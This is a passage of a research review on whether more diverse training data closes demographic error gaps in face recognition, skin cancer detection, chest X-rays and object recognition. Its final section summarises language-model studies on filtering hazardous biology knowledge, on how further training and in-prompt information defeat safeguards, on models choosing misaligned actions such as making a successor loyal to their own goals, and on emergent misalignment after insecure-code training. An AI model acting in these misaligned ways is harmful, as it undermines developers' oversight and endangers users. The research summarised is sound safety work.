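| Softmax | 5.64 | 2.95 | 0.98 | 0.58 |
| CosFace | 4.46 | 2.19 | 1.76 | 0.95 |
| ArcFace | 3.50 | 2.46 | 2.21 | 1.59 |

In every row, adaptive margins narrowed the gap more than rebalancing did, and the two together narrowed it most. But the softmax results probably overstate the benefit of adaptive margins. Ordinary softmax has no margin, and the adaptive version gave one to every group except Caucasians, so some of the benefit may come from using a stricter loss function on the other groups. With ArcFace, where every group already had a margin of 0.3, adaptive margins cut the gap by 37% and balanced data cut it by 30%. That difference is too small to show which works better, given that BUPT-Balancedface also has fewer people.

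Wang and Deng also tried fixed margins that were larger for groups with fewer photographs. With ArcFace, this left a gap of 2.63 points, compared with 2.21 for adaptive margins. The fixed margins didn't help with Asian faces, which outnumber Indian and African ones in BUPT-Globalface but were still hard for the network to tell apart. A group's share of the data is therefore a poor guide to how much extra help it needs.

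Like the other results on RFW, these don't show what happens to the gap in false matches at strict thresholds.

### What Idemia has said about its method

Idemia disclosed in 2018 that it uses its loss function to reduce demographic gaps. Its algorithms have since done well in NIST's tests, including the 2019 search algorithm, which had no detectable gap in false positives.

In 2022, Idemia announced that a newer algorithm, Idemia-009, had nearly identical false match rates across groups and was more than twice as fair as the 20 most accurate competing algorithms. This is Idemia's own reading of NIST's figures, and "twice as fair" depends on how fairness is measured. According to Biometric Update's *Idemia claims fairest facial verification among most accurate algorithms*, the algorithm ranked fourth for accuracy on three of NIST's sets of photographs.

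These results show that a commercial algorithm can combine high accuracy with a small gap, but not that the cost function is the reason. Identity Week's *Idemia top scorer in fair match rates* reports that Idemia has also prioritized collecting balanced training data. To separate the effect of the cost function from that of the data, the company would have to publish results for networks trained on the same photographs with and without its cost function.

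### Searching for a fairer architecture

The main case for architecture comes from *Rethinking Bias Mitigation* (Dooley, Dickerson and colleagues, 2022). They trained 29 architectures on versions of CelebA and VGGFace2 balanced by sex. Over 355 training runs, they also varied the loss function, the optimiser (the rule for adjusting the model's weights) and the learning rate (the size of each adjustment), but kept the data in each collection the same.

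Their main fairness measure is rank disparity. For each test photograph, they counted the photographs of other people that the network placed closer to it than the nearest photograph of the same person. A count of zero means that a search would find the right person. Rank disparity is the difference between the average counts for men and women.

Fairness varied a lot between architectures and was only weakly correlated with accuracy. Among networks with error rates below 30%, the correlation between error and rank disparity was 0.11 on CelebA and 0.29 on VGGFace2. The number of parameters in a network had no significant relationship with fairness. Choosing the most accurate or the largest network therefore does not reliably produce a fair one.

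Dooley and colleagues then had a program search for better designs. It started from the Dual Path Network, which had the lowest error in the first experiment and repeats a block of three operations. The program could choose from nine options for each operation, giving 729 possible designs, and could also change the loss function, optimiser and learning rate. It searched for combinations with both low error and low rank disparity. The researchers retrained the best ones from three random starting points to check that the results were stable.

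They compared the new designs with standard networks after adding one of three bias corrections. One correction deliberately mislabels some training photographs of the group with higher accuracy, another uses different margins for different groups, and the third removes information about sex from the embeddings.

The table gives the results on VGGFace2. The ratio of women's errors to men's is calculated from the paper's other fairness measures.

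| Network | Error rate | Rank disparity | Women's errors ÷ men's | Lowest rank disparity with a correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New design | 3.7% | 0.23 | 2.4 | 0.18 |
| Dual Path Network | 3.6% or 4.0% | 0.27 | 2.9 | 0.32 |
| ReXNet | 4.1% | 0.27 | 2.5 | 0.25 |
| Swin | 5.5% | 0.38 | 2.5 | 0.25 |

The new design had a lower rank disparity than any standard network, even after a correction. But the improvement was modest, and the new design still made about 2.4 times as many errors on women as on men. It isn't clear that it is also the most accurate, because the paper gives two different error rates for the Dual Path Network.

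The improvement looks larger on CelebA. The best new design had an error rate of 3.2% and a rank disparity of 1.96, while ArcFace with its most accurate correction had 9.1% and 3.00. But the paper gives ArcFace's uncorrected error on CelebA as 11.3% in one place and 4.35% in another, so the table may make ArcFace look worse than it is.

The advantage carried over to photographs and groups that the search hadn't used. On RFW, no standard network was both more accurate and fairer by race than the new designs on any of five fairness measures. On AgeDB, a collection with a wide range of ages, the new VGGFace2 design had a gap of 18.8 points between age groups, while the standard networks had gaps of 21.1 to 28.9 points and were less accurate.

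However, all these networks are weak by current standards. The new VGGFace2 design scored 96.6% on Labeled Faces in the Wild, an older test on which networks trained on millions of photographs usually exceed 99%. The benefit of an architecture may shrink as training data grows.

The experiments by Dooley and colleagues support the claim that architecture and training settings can change the gap when the data stays the same, but not their broader conclusion that biases are inherent in the architectures themselves. Rank disparity is also calculated without a match threshold, so it can't show whether the new designs reduce the gap in false matches.

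### Have newer networks solved the problem?

Swin had the highest error rate and the largest rank disparity of the four models in the table above. It is a transformer, a newer type of architecture than the convolutional networks used in most of the rebalancing experiments. One example is not enough to tell how transformers compare in general, but it shows that newer architectures aren't always fairer.

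Large gaps also remain in recent commercial software, whatever its architecture. In one search test in Grother's June 2026 slides, the false positive rate was about 1 in 16 for East Asian women and 1 in 1,300 for Eastern European men. In *Review of Demographic Fairness in Face Recognition*, Kotwal and Marcel (2025) still treat unequal performance as a critical research problem.

Some developers now start from a foundation model, a large network already trained on a broad range of images, and adapt it to faces. Comparing such a model with an older face network can't show whether architecture matters more than data, since the foundation model has both a different architecture and far more varied training images. If the photographs used to adapt the model are unbalanced, adapting it can improve overall accuracy while widening the error gap between demographic groups.

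### Removing what members of a group share

Another approach edits the network's embeddings without changing the network. It relies on the finding that face recognition algorithms give higher similarity scores to pairs of different people of the same race and sex.

*Quantifying the Extent to Which Race and Gender Features Determine Identity* (Howard, Sirotin and colleagues, 2020) tested five commercial face algorithms and one iris algorithm on 333 volunteers. All five face algorithms gave pairs of strangers higher similarity scores if they were of the same race and sex. The iris algorithm did not, even though both people and software can often tell someone's race and sex from an image of the eye region. An algorithm can therefore identify people without relying on features linked to race and sex.

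The researchers broke each algorithm's scores down into 333 patterns of similarity between people and checked which patterns grouped people by race and sex more than chance would. On average, 14 patterns did so for the face algorithms, compared with about 3 expected by chance. This grouping accounted for 10% of the variation in the face algorithms' scores, ranging from 6% to 14% between algorithms, and less than 2% of the variation in the iris algorithm's scores.

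A simplified example shows how a shared pattern can create a gap. Suppose every embedding has length 1, members of a group share a component of size a, and the rest of each person's embedding is unrelated to anyone else's. The similarity between two strangers in the group then averages a². If a is 0.3 for one group and 0.5 for another, the averages are 0.09 and 0.25, so the second group will have more false matches at the same threshold. Removing the shared component brings both averages to about zero.

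In *Feature Vector Clustering*, Vemury, Howard and Sirotin (2022) removed demographic patterns from the embeddings of two ArcFace networks, one trained on MS-Celeb-1M and the other on Glint-360K. They used embeddings from a demographically balanced set of photographs to find the patterns that grouped people by race and sex, then built a matrix that deletes those patterns from any embedding the same network produces. An operator could apply the matrix to a new photograph's embedding without knowing the person's group or retraining the network.

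Fairness improved on all five measures for both networks, including for people whose photographs hadn't been used to find the patterns. But the test on new people was small, with 192 photographs each compared with all 192, or 36,864 comparisons. If each photograph showed a different person, there were about 18,000 distinct impostor pairs. At the overall false match rate of 1 in 1,000, that would give only about 18 false matches across all the groups.

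The evidence on accuracy is mixed. In the 2020 study, removing the patterns moved genuine and impostor scores closer together, so the algorithms had less information for telling people apart. According to Biometric Update's *American researchers probe where biometric bias comes in*, a paper on the later work reported greater fairness with no fall in true match rates. Both results can be right, because a genuine pair that scores far above the threshold can still match with a somewhat lower score.

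The method may also make the remaining errors easier to catch. Vemury and colleagues note that 80% of the false positives they examined matched people of the same race and sex, and human reviewers find such matches hard to reject. After the editing, some searches returned a more varied list of candidates, including people a reviewer could easily rule out.

The shared patterns may depend on the training data. *Gendered Differences in Face Recognition Accuracy* (2021) found that embeddings of different women clustered together more than those of different men. In one comparison using a network trained on equal numbers of women and men, the men's embeddings clustered slightly more, and women had a slightly lower false match rate. More balanced data might therefore prevent some of the clustering that this method removes.

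### The levelling-down objection

A method can also shrink a gap by making the system worse for the group it serves best, which critics call levelling down. Suppose a network has an error rate of 2% for group A and 5% for group B, and the developer can't find a way to get B below 5%. If the developer insists on equal rates, the most accurate option left is 5% for both, which makes group A worse off without helping group B.

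*Leveling Down in Computer Vision* (Zietlow and others, 2022) reports that existing fairness methods mostly narrowed gaps in image classifiers by reducing performance for every group, with the largest losses for the groups that had been doing best. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) argues that such losses follow naturally from maximising accuracy while requiring equality.

One of the corrections in the architecture study had this effect. Adding deliberate mislabelling to the new VGGFace2 design made the network fairer by every measure in the paper, lowering its rank disparity from 0.23 to 0.18, but raised its overall error from 3.7% to 4.95%. If the test had equal numbers of photographs of women and men, the published measures imply that the error rate rose for both sexes, from about 2.2% to 4.1% for men and from about 5.2% to 5.8% for women.

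The same correction gave one of the CelebA designs a rank disparity of only 0.03, but raised its error rate from 3.25% to 5.20%. With the other two CelebA designs, it roughly tripled or quadrupled the error rate and more than doubled the rank disparity, so the correction doesn't reliably reduce disparity even when it makes the system less accurate.

Adaptive margins do much better on this test. With ArcFace's loss and BUPT-Globalface, they cut errors on Asian and African faces by about 1 percentage point each. Errors on Caucasian faces rose by 0.3 points, and errors on Indian faces barely changed. With BUPT-Balancedface, Asian and African errors again fell by about a point, and no group's errors rose. The objection applies to some methods, but not to changing the training objective in general.

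Rebalancing the data can also narrow the gap by raising error rates for the groups that had the lowest ones, as switching to BUPT-Balancedface did with ArcFace's loss. A narrower gap is therefore hard to interpret for any method without each group's error rate before and after.

### Changing the data and the network together

To compare the effects of data and architecture, researchers need to train several architectures on several mixes of faces. Cherepanova and colleagues did this on a small scale in their search experiments, using three architectures and two loss functions.

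Their results suggest that data matters more than architecture. Raising the share of women in the training data to half narrowed the gap in all six networks, and the ratio of women's errors to men's was then almost the same in each. But they tested only three architectures, compared with the 29 that Dooley and colleagues tried, and none of the three was designed to be fair. Repeating a search for fair architectures on several mixes of faces would be a much better test.

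Wang and Deng's comparison is more informative about the training objective. Its row for 12,000 people gives the cleanest comparison because the number of people stayed the same. Rebalancing alone removed 2.2 percentage points of the gap, adaptive margins alone removed 4.5, and both together removed 6.2. Wang and Deng apparently trained each network only once. They also didn't test fully equal groups in this series, and doing so might have made rebalancing look better.

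Rebalancing the data narrowed the gap by 2.2 points with the ordinary loss function but by only 1.7 with adaptive margins, which had already eliminated some of the errors that rebalancing would have prevented. How much a developer gains from more diverse data therefore depends on the loss function already in use, so even a perfect version of this experiment wouldn't give data and objective fixed shares of the gap.

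## Has more diverse data closed gaps in other vision systems?

More diverse data has come closer to closing gaps in some other vision tasks than in face recognition, most clearly in gender classification and skin cancer detection. In both, errors fell most for the group with the worst results, while accuracy for the other groups fell little or not at all. But the companies selling gender classifiers changed their models along with their data, and the skin cancer researchers tested their networks on photographs from the same clinics as the new training images.

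### Commercial gender classifiers

In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested gender classifiers from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ on official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three Nordic countries. A dermatologist labelled each person's skin on the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from I (lightest) to VI (darkest). The study grouped types I to III as lighter and IV to VI as darker.

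All three classifiers had their highest error rates on darker-skinned women, at 20.8% to 34.7%, and none exceeded 0.8% on lighter-skinned men.

The Nordic portraits had higher resolution and less variation in pose than the African ones, which could have explained the gap. So Buolamwini and Gebru looked separately at the 437 South Africans, whose portraits had consistent lighting and included people with both lighter and darker skin. Microsoft's classifier misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women and no one else. Only about 27 of the South Africans were lighter-skinned women, too few to rule out a small error rate, but a rate near 24% would almost certainly have produced at least one error.

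All three companies released new versions within seven months of learning the results. Raji and Buolamwini tested the new versions on the same portraits in August 2018 (*Actionable Auditing*, 2019). The gap in the table is the highest group error rate minus the lowest, in percentage points.

| Company | Error on darker-skinned women, 2017 | Same, 2018 | Gap, 2017 | Gap, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
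| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% | 34.4 | 16.7 |

Both audits used the same portraits, so the portraits must have contained enough information for a classifier to do well on darker-skinned women. General progress in the industry probably doesn't fully explain the improvement, because Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit hadn't covered, still had error rates of 31.4% and 22.5% on darker-skinned women in August 2018. But nobody had measured those two companies in 2017, so they may have improved from an even worse start.

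It is much harder to say how much of the improvement came from the data. Microsoft said it had expanded its training and benchmark datasets, collected new data with attention to skin tone, gender and age, and improved the classifier itself. The chief architect for IBM's Watson system told the MIT Media Lab that IBM's new model used half a million images "with balanced types" and a different neural network. Neither company published results with only the data changed.

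IBM's result suggests that a large balanced dataset isn't enough by itself. Its new classifier still misclassified one in six darker-skinned women, while Microsoft's misclassified about one in 66.

The companies' own figures are less reliable than the second audit. Microsoft announced that it had cut errors on people with darker skin by up to 20 times, but it had revised its benchmark as well as its software. IBM reported an error rate of 3.5% on darker-skinned women, using its own copy of the parliamentary test. It counted only predictions in which the classifier was more than 99% confident, which left out many hard cases.

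Even the second audit may make the new versions look more accurate than they are. Buolamwini and her colleagues hadn't given the companies the portraits, but they had explained in the original paper how to rebuild the set from parliamentary websites, and IBM did so. A company could have tuned its classifier to these faces, or to official portraits in general, and still have a large gap on everyday photographs.

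### Skin cancer on dark skin

The skin cancer evidence is better in one respect, because the researchers kept the network's design and reported the results of training it on new images.

*Disparities in Dermatology AI Performance on a Diverse, Curated Clinical Image Set* (Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues, 2022) introduced DDI, a set of 656 photographs of skin lesions from Stanford's clinics, all diagnosed by biopsy. It was the first public benchmark to include biopsy-proven cancers on dark skin. The main comparison used 208 photographs of light skin (types I and II) and 207 of dark skin (types V and VI), matched as closely as possible on diagnosis, age, sex and date.

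The study tested three existing algorithms and measured their accuracy by AUC, the probability that an algorithm scores a randomly chosen cancer higher than a randomly chosen benign lesion. Guessing would give 0.5. All three did worse on dark skin, where one of them, DeepDerm, did no better than guessing. At a threshold set on its original test images, DeepDerm detected 69% of cancers on light skin and 23% on dark skin (about 11 of 48).

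The researchers could retrain two of the algorithms, so they fine-tuned them, which means that they continued the training on photographs from DDI.

| Algorithm | Light skin, before | Dark skin, before | Light skin, after | Dark skin, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepDerm | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| HAM 10000 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.77 |

The gap disappeared with both algorithms, and accuracy rose for both groups. None of the face recognition experiments that rebalanced a training set had as good a result. Better photographs of light skin can't explain the original gap, because dermatologists rated the two groups' photographs about equally good.

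However, the new images differed from the old ones in more than skin tone. The HAM 10000 algorithm had trained only on dermoscopic images, which doctors take through a magnifying instrument held against the skin. DDI consists of ordinary clinic photographs and includes uncommon diseases that the original training sets mostly lacked. Some of the gain may therefore come from learning about Stanford's photographs and diseases. The results also don't show whether the gap would stay closed at another clinic, or whether an algorithm using a single threshold would miss cancers equally often in both groups, since AUC isn't measured at a single threshold.

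In an earlier version of the study, *Disparities in Dermatology AI*, Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues (2021) tried to close the gap without new data. They retrained DeepDerm with three methods meant to make a network work equally well across groups. With the best method, the AUC was 0.62 on light skin and 0.50 on dark skin, almost the same as before. They concluded that the problem was the lack of diverse data, not the training method.

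That conclusion is probably right, since a method can't give more weight to images that the training data barely contains. But the study didn't test the methods fairly, because they require a group label for each image and the training images had no skin tone labels. The researchers used each image's source dataset as a stand-in.

A developer who collects more photographs of dark skin also has to label them correctly. Many skin disease datasets rely on labels from dermatologists who judge from the photograph alone. When three dermatologists judged the DDI photographs this way, their majority verdict identified 72% of cancers on light skin and 59% on dark skin. A training set with such labels would list about two in five cancers on dark skin as benign.

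Skin tone may also be a proxy for the colour contrast between a lesion and the skin around it. *DDI-CoCo* (2024) sorted the DDI photographs by this contrast. Networks trained on standard images were more accurate when the contrast was high, and fine-tuning on the diverse photographs narrowed this gap too.

### Skin tone or disease?

A dermatology tool can fail on dark-skinned patients because its training data had few images of dark skin, or none of the diseases those patients have. Most public training images show possible cancers on light skin, while patients at a clinic in a poor country mostly have rashes and infections on darker skin.

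Kunwor, Poudel and colleagues (2026), in *Disease Burden over Skin Tone*, tried to separate the effects of disease and skin tone. They took a network that had trained on about 35,000 images of cancers and similar growths, kept it fixed, and trained a separate simple classifier on its embeddings for each test. Average accuracy across categories was 62% on the kinds of disease in the network's training images. On 6,517 photographs that mostly showed other conditions, such as eczema and infections, it was 21%, compared with 14% for guessing among the seven categories.

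The effect of skin tone was measured on the DDI photographs, where the task was to tell malignant lesions from benign ones. Of three skin tone groups, this network was least accurate on the lightest, 14 percentage points below the best group. With three other networks, the gap between the best and worst groups was 10 to 18 points, and its direction varied.

Kunwor and colleagues concluded that unfamiliar diseases matter more than skin tone, but the contrast is smaller than their raw figures suggest. The skin tone test had only two possible answers, so guessing would be right half the time. The 14-point difference between skin tones is therefore 28% of the distance between guessing and perfect accuracy. The fall from 62% to 21% for unfamiliar diseases is about 49% of the equivalent distance, so the effect of disease is less than twice as large. The skin tone figure is also very uncertain,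 as the researchers acknowledge. Each group had only 55 to 77 test photographs, and the best and worst of three small groups will differ somewhat by chance.

The study is therefore weak evidence that skin tone matters little, but fairly good evidence that training a network on photographs of cancer on dark skin won't enable it to recognise eczema on dark skin. *Closing the AI generalization gap* (2024) reached a similar conclusion using data from a remote diagnosis service. It found that the software's errors were associated with certain categories of disease and with photographs that showed a lot besides skin. After the researchers adjusted the model for the expected mix of conditions, it was as accurate as dermatologists on a new dataset.

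The effect of skin tone also varies by disease. In *Improving dermatology classifiers across populations using images generated by large diffusion models* (2022), networks trained only on the lightest skin recognised neutrophilic dermatoses, a family of inflammatory conditions, in 31% of cases on intermediate skin and 24% on the darkest skin. They recognised psoriasis in 50% of cases on intermediate skin and 75% on the darkest. So a developer can't assume that error rates will be highest on the skin tones furthest from the training data.

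The meta-analysis *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis* nevertheless reports a large gap, with an average AUC 0.07 lower on darker skin.

### Women and men in chest X-rays

Rebalancing experiments can be cleaner with chest X-rays, because hospitals have many images of both sexes. In *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*, Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020) trained networks to detect 14 chest diseases. The training sets were 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% female, each with the same number of images and the same number of cases of each disease. They repeated the experiment 20 times with different random selections, which most of the face recognition studies didn't do.

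Networks trained on X-rays from one sex did worse on the other. Even when a quarter of the training images came from the minority sex, accuracy for that sex was significantly lower than with an equal split. With an equal split, accuracy for each sex was about as good as when every training image came from that sex. The pattern held with three network designs and on a second collection of X-rays.

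Neither sex lost accuracy when half the training images were of the other sex. In face recognition, however, men usually had their best results from an all-male training set.

The practical benefit may still be small. When researchers repeat an experiment 20 times, even a tiny difference can be statistically significant, and in the experiments by Alloula and colleagues, the mix of men and women in chest X-ray data made little difference to accuracy. Real collections are also less lopsided than the ones in the experiment. The two that Larrazabal and colleagues used were originally about 44% and 40% female, so a hospital that balanced them would be correcting a much smaller imbalance than a 25/75 split.

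### Gaps that return at a new hospital

A shortage of training images from one group can't explain every error gap in chest X-ray models. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, trained 3,456 networks on chest X-rays from a Boston hospital. The networks' miss rate for enlarged hearts differed by about 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 to 100, even though the two groups made up similar shares of the images (14% and 15%).

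The networks seem to have used age as a shortcut. If a condition is much more common among older patients, a network can reduce its total errors by detecting signs of age and diagnosing young patients less readily. Yang and colleagues found that the more easily they could predict a patient's age, race or sex from a network's embeddings, the larger the gaps tended to be. For age and the label "no finding", meaning the X-ray looks healthy, the correlation was 0.82. Collecting more X-rays with the same link between age and disease would leave the shortcut in place.

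Rebalancing the training data by changing how often the network saw images from each group narrowed the gap in some cases. Two other corrections worked better. One gives more weight to the group with the highest error, and the other trains the network to discard information about which group a patient belongs to. Both could close the gap in missed cases of enlarged heart with little loss of overall accuracy.

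These results came from X-rays in the same collection. Yang and colleagues then ran the networks on X-rays from five other collections in the United States, Spain and Vietnam. For 16 combinations of diagnosis and patient characteristic, they checked whether the networks that were fairest in Boston were also fairest elsewhere. In five combinations the correlation was negative, so networks that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. In three others it was positive but weak.

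A gap can return when a network is used on X-rays from a different place. One network trained on X-rays from Stanford was equally likely to call a sick man or a sick woman healthy there. On the Boston X-rays, this error rose by 0.8 percentage points for men and 3.9 points for women, which opened a gap of about 3 points.

Yang and colleagues found that a developer with data from only one hospital does better by picking the network whose embeddings contain the least information about the patient's group than by picking the one with the smallest gap. But for the "no finding" label, the reliability of the fairer networks' probabilities tended to vary more across groups.

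Training data that covers more of the differences between hospitals might be part of the answer. In *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts*, Ktena, Wiles and colleagues (2024) added synthetic images of under-represented conditions and groups to the real ones, and reported fairer results in settings that differed from the training data. But the skin cancer result above hasn't had an equally hard test, and the chest X-ray results are a reason to run one before a clinic relies on that result.

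### Household objects around the world

Systems that name objects in photographs also have a demographic gap, even when the photographs show no people. In *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?* (2019), DeVries and colleagues tested six such systems on Dollar Street, a collection of photographs of household items from homes at different income levels. They report that accuracy was about 10% lower for homes with incomes under $50 a month than for homes with incomes over $3,500. It was also about 15 percentage points lower for items photographed in Somalia or Burkina Faso than for items photographed in the United States.

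The items themselves often look different. Dish soap comes in different forms in different countries, and people without a bathroom keep their toothbrushes elsewhere. *Pinpointing Why Object Recognition Performance Degrades Across Income Levels and Geographies* (2023) found that, in photographs of rich and poor homes, radios differed most in colour, shape and type, while floors differed in texture, pattern and camera angle.

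More varied photographs should help here, because a network that has never seen a certain kind of stove can learn it from labelled examples, and the evidence so far suggests that they do. The 2022 paper that released Dollar Street as a training set reported that it improved accuracy on items from poorer homes. Ramaswamy and others also argued for more varied training data in 2023, using GeoDE, a set of 61,940 photographs of 40 kinds of object that they commissioned from people in six world regions. Better accuracy for poorer homes doesn't by itself show that the gap closed, however, since accuracy for richer homes may rise as well.

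Collections meant to be diverse can be very uneven too. According to *Culture Affordance Atlas* (2025), Dollar Street has 4,704 photographs from India and 45 from Canada, with a median of 407 per country.

*Culture Affordance Atlas* also identifies a problem with Dollar Street's categories. Dollar Street labels a straw mat as a "bed" if the family sleeps on it, so a system that answers "mat" is marked wrong even though it has described the object correctly. The researchers therefore relabelled the photographs with both the object's ordinary name and its function, such as "object used for sleeping". Some of the measured gap between rich and poor homes may come from labels like these, in which case a developer should fix the labels before collecting more photographs.

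### Balanced labels can leave a bias in place

A network trained on equal numbers of men and women for every label can still associate some labels with one sex. Tianlu Wang and others demonstrated this in *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough* (2019). They selected photographs from two collections, one labelled with objects and the other with activities, so that each label appeared equally often with men and women, then trained networks to predict the labels.

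To measure bias, the researchers checked how well a second program could guess a person's gender from the labels alone. It guessed better from the networks' predicted labels than from the correct ones, which means the networks had strengthened the link between gender and the labels. Balancing the photographs didn't reduce this effect.

The likely reason is that photographs contain unlabelled features. Suppose a collection has equal numbers of men and women cooking, but children appear in many of the cooking photographs and are usually with women in the other photographs. The network may associate children with cooking and wrongly label women with children as cooking. A developer could balance for children as well, but there will always be other features to balance. Training the network to remove information about gender from its internal representation worked better, as a similar method did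 for the X-rays.

This study measured how much the predictions reveal about gender, so it doesn't show that the networks made more errors on one sex. But its implication also applies to error gaps, because a hidden feature can cause errors in one group. Sony AI's FHIBE, a benchmark published in November 2025, contains 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people who consented to take part and described themselves. Some models were less accurate for people who use the pronouns "she" and "her", which Sony traced partly to their more varied hairstyles.

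### Where data helps most

In each success, the group was probably scarce in the original training data, and the task had fixed categories, such as "malignant" and "benign". Recognition has no fixed categories, which might be why diversifying the data has done less for it.

Scarcity is the better supported explanation because it also matters in face recognition, where adding a missing group shrank the gap far more than adjusting the shares of groups already present. But Alloula and colleagues found that scarcity doesn't reliably predict which groups will benefit.

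Fixed categories can also let a network learn from very few examples. In the study by Kunwor and colleagues, a network that had already trained on a wide range of skin images reached 41% accuracy with ten labelled photographs per category, slightly more than it reached with the full training set. The cancer-trained network reached only 19%. A few examples therefore seem to help much only when the network already detects the relevant features.

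Fixed categories alone may not be enough to close demographic gaps. When NIST tested six age-estimation algorithms in 2024, errors were almost always higher for women than for men, even though age means the same thing for everyone and developers can easily find photographs of women. The results don't show whether the training data, makeup or something else is responsible.

A direct test would be to train a gender classifier and a recognition network on the same photographs, using the same series of demographic mixes, and compare how fast each model's demographic error gap shrinks.

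A fair comparison would also need to measure both gaps in the same way. The second audit of gender classifiers shows improvement in percentage points, but large gaps remain when measured as ratios, which is how researchers usually describe gaps in false matches. In 2018, Face++'s error rate was still about 8 times as high for darker-skinned women as for lighter-skinned men, and IBM's was about 65 times as high. Microsoft's ratio is undefined because its classifier made no errors on lighter-skinned men.

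## What does this imply for correcting other faults of AI behaviour through data alone?

Experiments on language models, the systems behind chatbots, partly support the idea that changing a model's training data should correct bad behaviour that the data caused. Removing a subject from the training text can leave a model without knowledge of it, and adding text about well-behaved AI can improve a model's choices in simple tests. But a user can supply the missing knowledge in the prompt, and a small amount of further training can reverse a tendency that the earlier text produced.

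A language model is trained in stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, mostly from the web. In post-training, the developer trains it on example conversations and often uses reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. A developer can change the data at any stage, and the choice of stage affects the result.

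### Removing hazardous knowledge

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested in *Deep Ignorance* whether filtering the pretraining text could keep a model ignorant of biology useful for weapons. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). To build the filters, they used another language model to list key terms from 24,453 documents on hazardous biology. The stricter filter removed every document containing at least two of those terms, about 8% of the pretraining documents.

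On a four-option test of the models' knowledge, guessing would score 25% and the unfiltered model scored about 50%. Filtering suppressed the knowledge about as well as the best safeguards that developers add after pretraining, with no visible loss of other abilities.

Further training usually breaks the older safeguards within several hundred steps. When the researchers used it to try to put the hazardous knowledge back, the models trained on filtered data showed substantial resistance for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of text on the subject.

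This resembles the experiments that left a racial group out of a face recognition training set, where errors on African faces more than tripled. Leaving something out entirely has a large effect in both fields, but here the developer wants the model to do badly on what was left out.

But filtering only affects what the model has learned. When the hazardous information was in the prompt, as it would be if the model had a search tool, the filtered models could use it. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering worked well alongside circuit breaking, a method that disrupts a model's processing of harmful material. No defence they tested withstood an attack that combined further training with hazardous information in the prompt.

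Filtering also works better for some faults than others. Instructions for growing a pathogen appear in a small share of documents, which a filter can find. But deception appears in novels, news reports and history books, so a developer could hardly remove every example and still have a useful model.

### Adding text about well-behaved AI

A developer can instead add examples of the behaviour they want. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four models of the same size as those in *Deep Ignorance*, changing only the text about AI. They trained one on ordinary web text and another on web text with most discussion of AI filtered out. For the last two, they added artificial documents, about 1% of the total, that showed AI systems behaving either badly or well in high-stakes situations.

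The researchers tested the models on 4,174 questions, each with a good and a bad option. In one, an AI has to design its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to its own. The artificial documents covered the situations in 2,671 of the questions. The other 1,503 came from a textbook, and they wrote no documents for those.

The table gives the share of bad choices when the prompt told the model that it was an AI.

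| Pretraining text | Covered questions, before post-training | Other questions, before | Covered questions, after post-training | Other questions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% | 41% | 39% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% | 31% | 26% |
| Badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% | 27% | 19% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% | 12% | 10% |

Adding documents about well-behaved AI had a large effect, even on questions the documents didn't cover, and worked better than removing text about AI. Tice and colleagues point out that the model trained on filtered data had seen almost no examples of an AI in a high-stakes situation, while the added documents often described an AI that considered a bad action and rejected it.

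The starting figure of 45% is weak evidence that ordinary web text makes a model prefer bad actions, because a model that chose at random would pick the bad option half the time. The fall to 9% is much better evidence that the added documents taught a preference for good actions.

The preference lasted through the later training the researchers tried. All four models were post-trained in the same way, first on about two million conversations and then on pairs of better and worse answers. Afterwards, when the prompt also told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained with the good examples chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. Another 728 million tokens of training on Python code and multiple-choice questions left these rates roughly unchanged.

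Still, these are small models that answered two-option questions. Tice and colleagues trained only one model on each version of the text and didn't try reinforcement learning. The added documents also lowered the average score on seven tests of general ability by 2 to 4 percentage points.

### A dataset's label is a poor guide to its effect

Surprisingly, the model trained on extra documents about badly behaved AI made fewer bad choices after post-training than the ordinary model (27% against 41%, third row of the table). Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to a bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to target.

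The timing of the documents seems to matter a great deal. Adding the same kind of documents only in the last tenth of pretraining, or in a short extra stage after it, led to a rate of 47% or 48% after post-training, worse than the ordinary model's. A developer who knew only that a dataset contained "misaligned AI" couldn't have predicted whether it would help or harm.

Good examples also varied in their effect. Tice and colleagues tried fiction with admirable AI characters, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion. These stories worked much less well than documents describing specific high-stakes choices.

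The best-known demonstration of this problem is "emergent misalignment", which Betley and others described in 2025. They trained language models to write insecure code without warning the user, and the models then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. In a control experiment, the code was the same but the user asked for insecure examples for a computer security class, and the broad misbehaviour did not appear. Checking only the code would not have distinguished the two datasets.

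Better pretraining text didn't stop later training on harmful advice from making models broadly misaligned. Tice and colleagues continued training their four models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless suggestions about extreme sports. Each dataset had this effect on all four models, and no model was consistently more resistant than the others. After training on the financial advice, the model that had earlier trained on documents about well-behaved AI answered a question about ruling the world by recommending absolute censorship.

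The result also depends on the model's state before the narrow training. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that the misbehaviour was broad but uneven across questions. They used a model's internal activity on the same questions before the narrow training to partly predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards.

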